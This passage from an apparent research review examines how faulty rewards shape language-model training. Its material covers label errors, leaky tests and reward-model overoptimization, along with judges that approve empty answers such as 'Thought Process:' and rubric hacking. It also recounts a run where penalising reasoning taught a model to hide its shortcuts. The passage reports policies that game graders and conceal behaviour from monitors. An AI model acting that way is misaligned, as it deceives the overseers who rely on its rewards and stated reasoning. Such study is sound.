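The researchers picked those 50 items because the old and new labels disagreed most on them, so the difference is smaller on a typical item. On 887 items the scores were 62.6% and 71.4%, but most of the reference answers for that test came from the same procedure as the new training labels, which favours the second model.

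Up to 7.4 of the 8.7 points between the two models could come from 66 of the 887 items, where the new label was that the notes don't contain enough information to compute the score. The original labels never allowed that answer, so a model trained on them never earned a reward for giving it. A search agent that has to answer without evidence is in much the same position.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

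In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, which is unrelated to the SearchGym paper, Zhang (2026) ran the same kind of comparison on programming tasks from MBPP and found almost no effect. MBPP has about three tests per task. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105, which catch many wrong programs that the original tests accept. Zhang used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 tasks, with one condition rewarding it for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra ones. Each condition had five runs of 400 steps.

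Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance, including a rule that a loss of less than 1.5 points would count as harmless. The original tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points. On new tasks, all graded with the extra tests, the model trained on the original tests scored 0.2 points lower, and the upper bound on the loss was 0.75 points.

About 15% of the programs that earned a reward from the original tests failed the extra ones, and this share didn't grow during training. It also didn't grow in 800-step runs with two other small models, although a modest increase for one of them could have gone undetected. Untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. Training therefore seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the models to exploit the tests.

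This is good evidence that tests can accept some wrong programs without doing much harm, but it has two limits. First, the extra tests have errors of their own. Zhang found that only about half of the rewarded programs that failed them were definitely wrong. The experiment therefore compared a reward that was too generous with one that was sometimes too strict, and the effects of their errors may have partly cancelled out.

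These models also learned little from either reward. They improved by only 2 to 3 points on new MBPP tasks and by less than 2 on a second benchmark, so a loss of 0.75 points would be a large part of the gain. Longer training or a larger model could show a difference that this experiment could not have detected.

### Why the losses differ

The main difference is whether correct answers still earned a reward. The original MBPP tests accept most correct programs and some wrong ones, so J stays positive on most tasks, and the theory predicts that the policy will still improve, but more slowly. When a label is false, every correct answer that differs from it goes unrewarded, so the policy can learn either something false or nothing from that question.

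In about 12% of the programming groups where at least one program passed the original tests, however, all the passing programs failed the extra tests, so GRPO reinforced only programs that failed them. But these errors had little in common. For the task that produced the most persistent errors, the 55 programs confirmed as wrong were all different. Half of the undeserved rewards also came from 18 of the 250 tasks. The policy could hardly learn a general habit from such errors, whereas BIRD's reference queries left out DISTINCT in many places and the model learned to do the same.

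Gupta and Joshi explain the contrast similarly, arguing that errors cause plateaus or collapse when the policy can learn to trigger them, while other systematic errors lower accuracy gradually or have little effect. They put the wrong mathematical labels and the leaky tests in the second group. BIRD's errors are harder to place because a policy can easily learn to leave out DISTINCT, yet there is no report that those runs collapsed. However, the researchers deliberately didn't track test accuracy during training, so a late decline would not have shown up.

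Rejecting correct answers can also lower a model's final score without causing a collapse. Gupta and Joshi report that in the *TinyV* experiments on mathematics, a model trained with a rule-based checker reached 51.8%, compared with 54.5% when a second model accepted correct answers the checker had rejected.

None of these experiments corrected the labels that the SearchGym audit flagged, so we can only estimate their effect. If search resembles mathematics, where having 10% of labels wrong lowered scores by 1.5 points, the 2.82% flagged for factual errors would lower them by about half a point. The loss could be several times larger if the audit missed most of the false labels, or if training on outdated labels led agents to answer from memory. But the missing documents affected more than a third of Zhao and colleagues' questions and lowered the Search-R1 agent's score by only 5.8 points,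 so it would be surprising if a few per cent of false labels made a similar agent collapse.

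## Learned reward models and judges

A trained model used as a grader can make the same mistake on every question, and it may make more mistakes as training goes on, because the policy starts to write answers unlike those the grader learned from. Training against such graders has produced complete collapses, while retraining on uncorrected data mostly did not. Search-R1's exact-match reward avoids this problem, but an agent graded by a language model, such as Wan and colleagues', may have it.

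### Old answers and a new policy

To build a reward model, developers typically sample pairs of answers from a policy and have people mark the better one in each pair. They then train a language model to give the preferred answers higher scores. During reinforcement learning, this model scores answers that nobody has compared. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains that this is risky because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length, so the reward model has seen almost none of them. As the policy learns, its answers move away from those few, and the reward model has to extrapolate.

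There are few direct measurements of this effect. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of a verifier that had no reference answers. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers got stronger. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. But this test compared different models and didn't follow one policy through training. Gupta and Joshi also cite a reward model that lost accuracy during reinforcement learning. For graders that have a reference answer, they treat falling accuracy as a hypothesis.

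### Overoptimization

In the classic experiment, which predates today's search agents, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested how long a policy can train against an imperfect reward model before it gets worse (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*). Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then used PPO to train a policy against each small model and tracked the policy's scores from both the small model and the gold model.

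The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

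where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). The formula also implies that the policy loses everything it gained by the time d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak.

Reward models that were larger or trained on more comparisons led to higher gold scores, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point made it stop earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence and did not raise the peak. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

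The fall in the gold score also implies that either the noise in the small model's score is not normally distributed or the model makes errors that the policy can seek out. If the score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a policy selected for high scores would owe part of its score to lucky noise. It would gain less than it appeared to, but its true score would still rise whenever its measured score did. This resembles the earlier result that random errors shrink the signal without reversing it.

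*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard, Gao and colleagues' formula fitted well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

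Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, and the developer has M comparisons. If the policy's KL divergence is at most K, its expected gain is at most

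σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The logarithm appears because the best of N draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. If every answer is relevant, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million therefore raises the bound by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It gives developers a reason to let the policy move further only when they have much more data. But the rule describes a ceiling that levels off, so it doesn't predict how far the true score falls if training continues.

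### Judges that approve empty answers

A verifier that can compare an answer with a reference should have an easier job than a reward model. Even so, Gupta and Joshi report high error rates for some of them:

| Grader | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on other problems | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

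J is well above zero in every row, so a policy should learn from any of these graders if the errors are random, but the danger is that some errors are not random.

When one of their training runs collapsed, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) discovered that a judge model can accept answers that contain no solution. They were training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 30,000 questions, with the 72-billion-parameter version as judge. The smaller model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94.26% of the finished model's outputs consisted only of "Thought Process:", and most of the rest were similar openings with no solution. The judge marked about 90% of these outputs correct. A small penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent the collapse.

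The researchers then gave a range of judges ten empty responses, along with questions and reference answers from five benchmarks. The responses were a blank space, three punctuation marks, two stock openings, and the word "Solution" in four languages. None of them answers a question, so every approval is a false positive.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
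| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

These judges are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But larger judges were not always safer. Among the Qwen models, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter judges combined fairly low false-positive rates with good accuracy, while the largest did much worse. Zhao, Liu and colleagues suspect that a large model solves the problem itself and then compares the reference with its own solution instead of with the response it should grade. When they removed the question from the prompt, the 72-billion-parameter judge's false-positive rate on grade-school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. On open-ended questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so their explanation is probably incomplete.

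Whether a policy finds such a weakness depends partly on chance. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy trained on mathematics against a yes-or-no judge collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly into empty answers.

Ordinary reward models can also be exploited. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open ones on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit the grader. On average, the models scored the good answer higher in 67.53% to 84.07% of pairs, but several did worse than chance on particular kinds of attack. Here too, the largest model, with 20 billion parameters, scored below several smaller ones in most categories.

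### Rewarding every step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. This should make it harder to earn a reward with an empty response or a lucky guess. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on competition problems, using a process reward model as the only source of reward.

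With a model from the Skywork family as grader, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the policy never got more than 4% of the problems right. To find out what the grader was rewarding, the researchers rephrased the policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics:

| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |
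| Trained policy | 0.641 |

Training raised the reward by 0.395, and rephrasing the solutions removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the 43% to style and the rest to content. But the policy solved so few problems that better mathematics can't explain most of the remaining 57%. They also seem to have rephrased only the trained policy's solutions, so part of the drop may come from the rephrasing itself.

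That part is probably small. In a separate test on ordinary solutions, rephrasing changed a larger Skywork model's score by only 0.02 on average. If the smaller model behaves similarly, a developer who ran this test before training would have concluded that style does not affect the grader's scores, even though the policy later developed a style that did.

The second grader, from the Qwen family, scored a solution by its worst step. The policy learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. This sentence contains no mathematical error, so the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to zero.

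The Qwen grader had earlier passed a test designed to find such weaknesses. Tiwari and colleagues had used its gradients to search for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of faulty solutions, but found none. The same attack on the small Skywork model raised the average score from 0.237 to 0.954. The attack failed on the Qwen grader because adding text to a solution leaves the faulty step in place, and that step still determines the score, but a policy can leave the step out.

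### A misread rubric and a bad rubric

Many useful answers, such as medical advice, can't be checked against a short reference. Developers can instead write a rubric of weighted criteria for each question and have a language model decide which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The reward can be wrong if the judge misreads the rubric or the rubric lists the wrong criteria.

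Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong judge in others. A panel of three stronger models from different companies, not used in training, graded the Qwen model's answers with the same rubrics.

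Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at newly credited criteria, which the training judge accepted but had not accepted at the previous check. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. The table compares these results with the judges' errors on answers from the untrained model.

| Judge and subject | Criteria wrongly accepted before training | Criteria wrongly rejected before training | Wrong share of new credits during training |
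|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 19.8% | 4.4% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Mahmoud and colleagues call the figures in the two middle columns error rates, but the figures are shares of all verdicts, so they can't be used to calculate J.

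The share of wrong credits could have risen from 39% to 65% even if the weak judge made mistakes at a constant rate, because few new credits can be deserved once a policy stops improving. But the weak judge's total reward kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, which means undeserved credits were accumulating. The kinds of mistake hardly changed during training. The weak judge gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, for things the answer implied but didn't state, or for mentioning roughly the right topic. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often.

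The policies were also tested on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Each combination of judge and subject was run only once with this policy, but larger policies trained on the medical questions with the weak judge showed the same pattern.

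A better judge largely fixed the misreading, but the answers still got worse in other ways. Using the rubric, the panel chose the answers of the policy trained with the strong medical judge over those of the untrained model on 85.8% of questions. The same three models chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of questions when they compared them without a rubric. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

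The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9% on things it should avoid or get right. Training on them produced longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. If the designer wanted accurate answers, these rewards were false positives even when the judge applied every criterion correctly.

The comparison without a rubric also relies on language models, which may dislike long answers more than patients or doctors would. But that wouldn't obviously explain the increase in false claims. HealthBench can't settle this, because its rubrics also put most of their weight on what an answer should contain.

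### Graders in developers' own training

Companies run into these problems in their own training. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained a model to predict what a computer environment would return after an agent's action, such as a terminal's output after a command. A language model scored the predictions against a rubric. The trained model learned to add praise for its own work, such as a statement that the operation had succeeded and every field was correct.

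The team also tried asking a judge whether a prediction could have come from a real environment. Training with this reward barely converged, which the team blames mainly on false negatives, where the judge denied reward to good predictions. Even a prediction identical to the real output could fail, because the judge could not tell which was real.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a different mistake. In one training run, the penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had partly taught the model not to mention its shortcuts, so anyone who looked only at the written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement.

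### Accurate graders and better policies

Training with a more accurate grader often produces a better policy. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, a policy reached a best score of 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one.

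But the judge that rewarded "Thought Process:" would have passed this test easily. It scored 94.3% on VerifyBench, the benchmark from the study with the 92% figure, and agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers. Such tests use answers that models normally write, which almost never consist of only a stock opening.

A rough calculation shows that training can reinforce a judge's error even when the error is too rare to notice in a test. Suppose an untrained policy writes only "Thought process:" in one of every 10,000 answers, and the judge accepts it two-thirds of the time. This adds less than 0.01 percentage points to the judge's overall error rate. But four attempts at each of 30,000 questions, as in the collapsed run, produce 120,000 answers, so the phrase should appear about 12 times even before training makes it more common. If the policy's usual answers earn a reward less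 than two-thirds of the time, those appearances will on average make the phrase more likely.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a rubric judge to study how policies discover them. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies began exploiting six of the eight biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A short trial run could therefore miss weaknesses that policies exploit only later in training.

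A more accurate grader can also fail to improve the policy much. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify, a learned verifier, is far more accurate than the rule-based Math-Verify but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. One likely reason is that the errors of rule-based verifiers are mostly false negatives, which a policy can often tolerate or learn to avoid. In another case, a judge using a checklist trained better policies than specialised reward models did, even though it was less accurate on a standard benchmark.

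The type of grader may also matter. Huang and colleagues found that simple tricks worked up to 77.9% of the time on verifiers that write out their verdicts, while verifiers that only output a score held up well. When they trained a policy against a fine-tuned verifier of the first kind, the policy's reward began to diverge from its true accuracy at around step 450.

Developers can watch for this by having a second, stronger judge grade the policy's answers during training, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, but that judge can also be fooled. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that were trained against judges that reason before they decide, and that learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used to evaluate them. One of these policies won 89.6% of its comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

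## Measurements of hallucination before and after reinforcement learning

SearchGym argues that corrupted rewards teach agents to invent answers. Models often do invent more answers after reinforcement learning, but most of the measured increase can occur without corrupted rewards. Even when every answer is graded correctly, a model will learn to guess if admitting ignorance earns no reward.

### Why a correct reward favours guessing

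Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess scores p on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing is better whenever p is above zero, even if the guess is 99% likely to be wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that this holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way.

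A penalty c for wrong answers changes the calculation. A guess then earns p − (1 − p)c on average, which is above zero only if

p > c/(1 + c).

With a penalty of c = 3 for a wrong answer, guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model's confidence p is above 75%. (Kalai and colleagues give a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their formula gives 3.) A reward for abstaining has the same effect. If a wrong answer gets 0 and abstaining gets r, guessing has the higher expected reward when p > r, so r = 0.75 sets the same threshold as c = 3.

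GRPO can reinforce guessing when abstentions and wrong answers earn the same reward. Suppose a model abstains in four of eight attempts at a question and guesses in the other four, once correctly. The correct guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven attempts get −0.38, so guesses average +0.38 and abstentions −0.38. If all four guesses are wrong, every advantage is zero, so updates sometimes favor guessing but never abstaining.

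Kalai and colleagues point out that a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because an agent whose search fails still does better by guessing. They also argue that models invent facts before any reinforcement learning. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should invent at least about a fifth of birthdays. A study of how reinforcement learning affects hallucination therefore needs a baseline from before the reinforcement learning started.

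### Three causes that look alike

Training can encourage invented answers in at least three ways, which the *Lion King* question can illustrate:

| Cause | What the agent does | Reward | Are the data false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False label | Guesses "Kwaheri", which matches the label | 1 for a false answer | Yes |
| Unsupported success | Guesses "Rafiki" without evidence, and the label is correct | 1 for a true answer | No |
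| No credit for abstaining | Finds nothing and admits it | 0, as for a wrong answer | No |

Only a false label is a mismatch between the data and the world, though documents missing from the corpus make unsupported successes more common. False labels, missing documents and unsupported successes can all lead to the same confident, unsupported answers later, so counting hallucinations before and after training can't distinguish these causes. An experiment has to change one cause and hold the others fixed.

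### Refusing questions that have no answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used PPO to train four models on about 40,000 competition math problems. They then gave the models unanswerable questions, such as word problems with a necessary number removed. In every prompt, they told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know.

All four models refused less often after training. On one set of 600 word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% before training and 8% afterwards. Across three test sets, no trained model refused more than 16% of the unanswerable questions.

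Shi and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only a refusal earned a reward. The three larger models now refused 79% to 85% of the unanswerable word problems, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model refused only 4%. Accuracy on solvable problems usually fell by no more than 5 points, but by as much as 10 on a test of 40 competition problems.

Refusals returned once they could earn a reward, which suggests that the lack of reward was the main cause of their earlier decline. But the new reward still gave nothing for abstaining on a solvable problem. The models learned to recognise faulty questions, which is different from admitting that they can't solve a sound one.

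The models may also have learned to refuse too often. On factual questions without a known answer, such as where all aliens are located, two of the Qwen models refused 94% and 99% of the time. All the answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored just as well.

This remedy introduces its own label errors. Another language model edited solvable problems to make them unanswerable, and Shi and colleagues judged 86.93% of the edits in a sample to be correct. If some of the failed edits left problems answerable, the reward penalised models for finding the answers.

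### The same questions with a different reward

The clearest evidence that missing credit matters comes from *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which changed only the reward and kept the training questions and labels the same. *TruthRL* trained two models with GRPO. The two-level reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including abstaining. The three-level reward gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The table shows the percentages of wrong and right answers, averaged over four question-answering benchmarks; the models abstained on the rest.

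| Model | Before training: wrong, right | Two-level reward: wrong, right | Three-level reward: wrong, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, from memory | 61.4, 22.7 | 70.6, 28.6 | 12.9, 18.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, from memory | 53.1, 32.1 | 63.3, 36.7 | 20.5, 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | 46.5, 38.6 | 50.1, 47.9 | 14.6, 37.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with documents | 54.1, 37.7 | 47.7, 52.2 | 18.8, 44.4 |

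With the two-level reward, wrong answers became more common in three of the four settings because the models almost stopped abstaining. They abstained on 8% to 16% of questions before training and on at most 2% afterwards. The share of their answers that were right stayed about the same or rose. In the fourth setting, Llama with documents, wrong answers became less common because accuracy rose by more than abstention fell.

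The two rewards led to a difference of 29 to 58 points in wrong answers. False labels alone can't explain this gap, because both versions of each model trained on the same labels.

### Right answers from unsupported reasoning

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) argue that rewarding only the final answer makes reasoning models hallucinate more. They compared models with and without reasoning training on three benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, gave truthful answers to 45.2% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a set designed to elicit common misconceptions. DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model it was compared with, answered 53.0% truthfully.

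This is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because the pairs also differ in other ways. The largest drops were in models that were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning but had no reinforcement learning of this kind. One of them, with 7 billion parameters, scored 6.9% on TruthfulQA, compared with 36.7% for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. It also scored 11.6% on a test that asks which of two answers is correct, where guessing would score about 50%. A score so far below chance suggests that the model often failed to give a usable choice, which is a different problem from getting facts wrong.

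Li and Ng also read 200 cases that DeepSeek-V3 got right and DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to faulty reasoning steps. This is consistent with their explanation, but they chose only cases where R1 did worse.

Their remedy, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), targets correct answers reached through unsupported reasoning. A second model compares each sentence of the reasoning with the passages supplied for the question. It scores the sentence +1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. FSPO adds the average of these scores to the reward for the final answer. It also reverses a sentence's advantage when that conflicts with the sentence's score, so a false sentence becomes less likely even if the attempt reached the right answer, and a true one becomes more likely even if the attempt failed.

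A Qwen2.5 base model trained this way on 2,000 multi-step questions and 8,000 mathematical problems improved from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 48.0% to 83.0% on the two-answer test. Ordinary GRPO on the same data did worse on the two-answer test throughout training. The comparison with GRPO matters more than the improvement over the base model because it shows that checking the reasoning helped beyond training on the final answer alone.

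FSPO needs reliable evidence for each question, and a policy might learn to exploit the model that checks its output. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) criticises this kind of method for relying largely on external knowledge and revealing little about how errors arise during reasoning.

### Search agents without evidence

In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) ran the experiment closest to Search-R1. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with Search-R1's exact-match reward on multi-step questions, each with a known passage that states the answer. For the test, they removed that passage, then kept querying the search engine and removing passages until no result gave the answer. The prompt allowed the agent to abstain.

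The untrained model abstained on 47% of these questions. Within 100 training steps, this rate fell to between 3% and 14%, depending on the random seed. The training questions had evidence in the corpus, so the missing documents that Zhao and colleagues found can't explain the drop. False labels probably can't either, since each label came from a passage that states it. The lack of credit for abstaining is enough to explain the drop.

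But the untrained model wasn't especially good at detecting missing evidence. All the models that Yang and colleagues tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present. So training mostly removed a general tendency to abstain, only part of which was justified. The loss may also depend on the details of training. The original Search-R1 agent almost never abstained with its own prompt, but it abstained on 36.6% of the questions without evidence when the prompt allowed abstention.

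Agents may also accept a claim merely because many pages repeat it. Yang and colleagues added up to eight paraphrases of a false claim to the corpus and left the original evidence in place. The table shows how often agents switched to the false claim on questions that they had previously answered correctly:

| Agent | One false page | Three | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 41.9% | 57.2% | 58.8% |
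| Same model after exact-match training | 35.2% | 59.5% | 67.7% |
| Original Search-R1 | 46.0% | 63.3% | 69.1% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes agents more credulous. Their results with eight false pages support this, but with a single false page their trained agent was less credulous than the untrained one. The main problem was that agents stopped searching too early. With eight false pages, the trained agent switched on 81.9% of questions when it hadn't retrieved the original evidence and on 33.7% when it had.

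A reward designed to discourage unsupported right answers gives 1 for a right answer if the agent retrieved the passage that states it and 0.25 if it didn't. Giving the full reward in both cases made agents less likely to find the original evidence when eight pages repeated a true claim (26.3% instead of 31.3%). The 26.3% figure comes from a single run, so the benefit of the lower reward is uncertain.

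A test can also rule out memory as the source of a right answer. *ReSeek* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the people and things in existing questions with invented ones and added matching articles to Wikipedia. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model without search answered 0.1% of these questions correctly, compared with 13.4% of Natural Questions. A correct answer to such a question almost certainly came from the documents, although the agent could have misread them and been lucky.

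### What abstention costs

Rewarding abstention reduces wrong answers, but some right ones disappear too. Wei and colleagues trained Llama with four different rewards for abstaining, always giving +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If abstaining earns a, answering pays when p > (1 + a)/2. These are the results on CRAG, the benchmark whose training questions they used, with documents supplied:

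| Reward for abstaining | Threshold for answering | Wrong | Abstained | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 57.7% |
| 0 | 50% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 56.6% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 50.5% |

Raising the threshold from 0% to 50% removed 20.1 points of wrong answers and only 3.7 points of right ones. Raising it further to 75% removed 3.6 points of wrong answers and 6.1 points of right ones. This is expected, since at a 75% threshold the model should withhold some answers that are more likely to be right than wrong. Whether the higher threshold is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

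The three-level reward reduces right answers more on hard questions. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, Qwen with documents answered 22.8% correctly and 72.2% incorrectly after training with the two-level reward. After training with the three-level reward, it answered 8.4% correctly and 9.0% incorrectly.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), a different group from the SearchGym researchers, tried to reduce this problem for search agents in *To Answer or to Abstain*. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate 5,000 search attempts by a stronger model, then used GRPO with different rewards for abstaining. Right answers earned 1 and wrong answers 0.

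| Reward for abstaining | Right, of all questions | Abstained | Right, of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 74.7% |
| Adapted to each question | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

The adaptive version first estimates p, the rate at which the agent gets each question right, then sets the reward for abstaining at 1 − p^0.2. This reward is about 0.45 for a question the agent gets right 5% of the time and 0.13 for one it gets right half the time. A correction lowers the reward if the agent abstains too often and raises it if it abstains too seldom. The adaptive version gave more right answers and slightly higher reliability than a fixed reward of 0.2.

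It is unclear how well the result carries over to other tests. When Yang and colleagues tested a released version of this agent with its own prompt, they recorded no abstentions on questions without evidence. Either the behaviour didn't transfer, or their test didn't count this agent's way of declining to answer as an abstention.

A fixed reward for abstaining can also make an agent abstain far too often. Without the initial imitation stage, a reward of only 0.05 made the agent abstain on 99.9% of questions, although by the threshold calculation it should have answered whenever it was more than 5% sure. A likely explanation, from Yang and colleagues, is that GRPO can cancel the effect of the reward's size. Suppose two of eight attempts abstain, six are wrong, and a wrong answer scores c less than an abstention. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is proportional to c, so the abstentions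 get +1.73 and the wrong answers −0.58 whether c is 0.1 or 10.

This cancellation occurs only in groups without a right answer, so it does the most harm to models that often fail at every attempt. When Yang and colleagues trained agents with ordinary GRPO and a penalty of 0.1, the agents abstained on 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. The researchers therefore subtract the group's mean reward but don't divide by the standard deviation.

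Their finished agent still abstained often. The Qwen version abstained on 37.6% of questions when the evidence was missing and 27.8% when it was present. The Llama version distinguished the two cases better, at 52.5% and 25.0%. Some of the abstentions with evidence present may have been reasonable, because the agent may not have found that evidence. Forcing an agent to answer can test whether its abstentions are justified. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) reports that accuracy fell substantially when its agent had to answer questions it had declined, so the agent had at least tended to decline questions it was more likely to get wrong.

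Abstention rewards also make a faulty checker more harmful. If the checker wrongly rejects a share f of correct answers, an answer with probability p of being correct earns the reward with probability p(1 − f). Ignoring false positives, answering then pays only if

p > c/((1 + c)(1 − f)).

Huang and colleagues found that the rule-based mathematics checkers they tested rejected 14% of correct answers on average. A checker with this error rate would raise the threshold from 50% to 58% when c = 1, and from 75% to 87% when c = 3. If the label is false, every correct answer incurs the penalty, so the policy earns more reward by abstaining, even on a question it can answer correctly.

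### How much comes from false labels

Nobody has measured how many of a search agent's invented answers come from false labels. False labels seem to affect only a few per cent of questions, though the SearchGym audit probably missed some. The lack of credit for abstaining affects every question the agent might otherwise decline, so it is probably a much larger cause, unless many of the false labels also reward guessing.

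A direct test would train four agents on the same questions and documents, one for each combination of labels (correct or partly false) and reward (with or without credit for abstaining). Researchers would then count the answers that the retrieved pages don't support, including correct ones. Zhu and Kang's comparisons of true and false labels come closest to the label half of this design, but they measured accuracy, not unsupported answers.

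## Observed collapses of search agents and their rival explanations

Training runs for search agents collapse, but label errors are probably not the main cause. Several groups have trained agents on Search-R1's questions, labels and documents and prevented the collapse by changing only how the training algorithm computes updates from rewards. Training also collapses for language-model agents in games that have no labels.

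### Two curves from two different experiments

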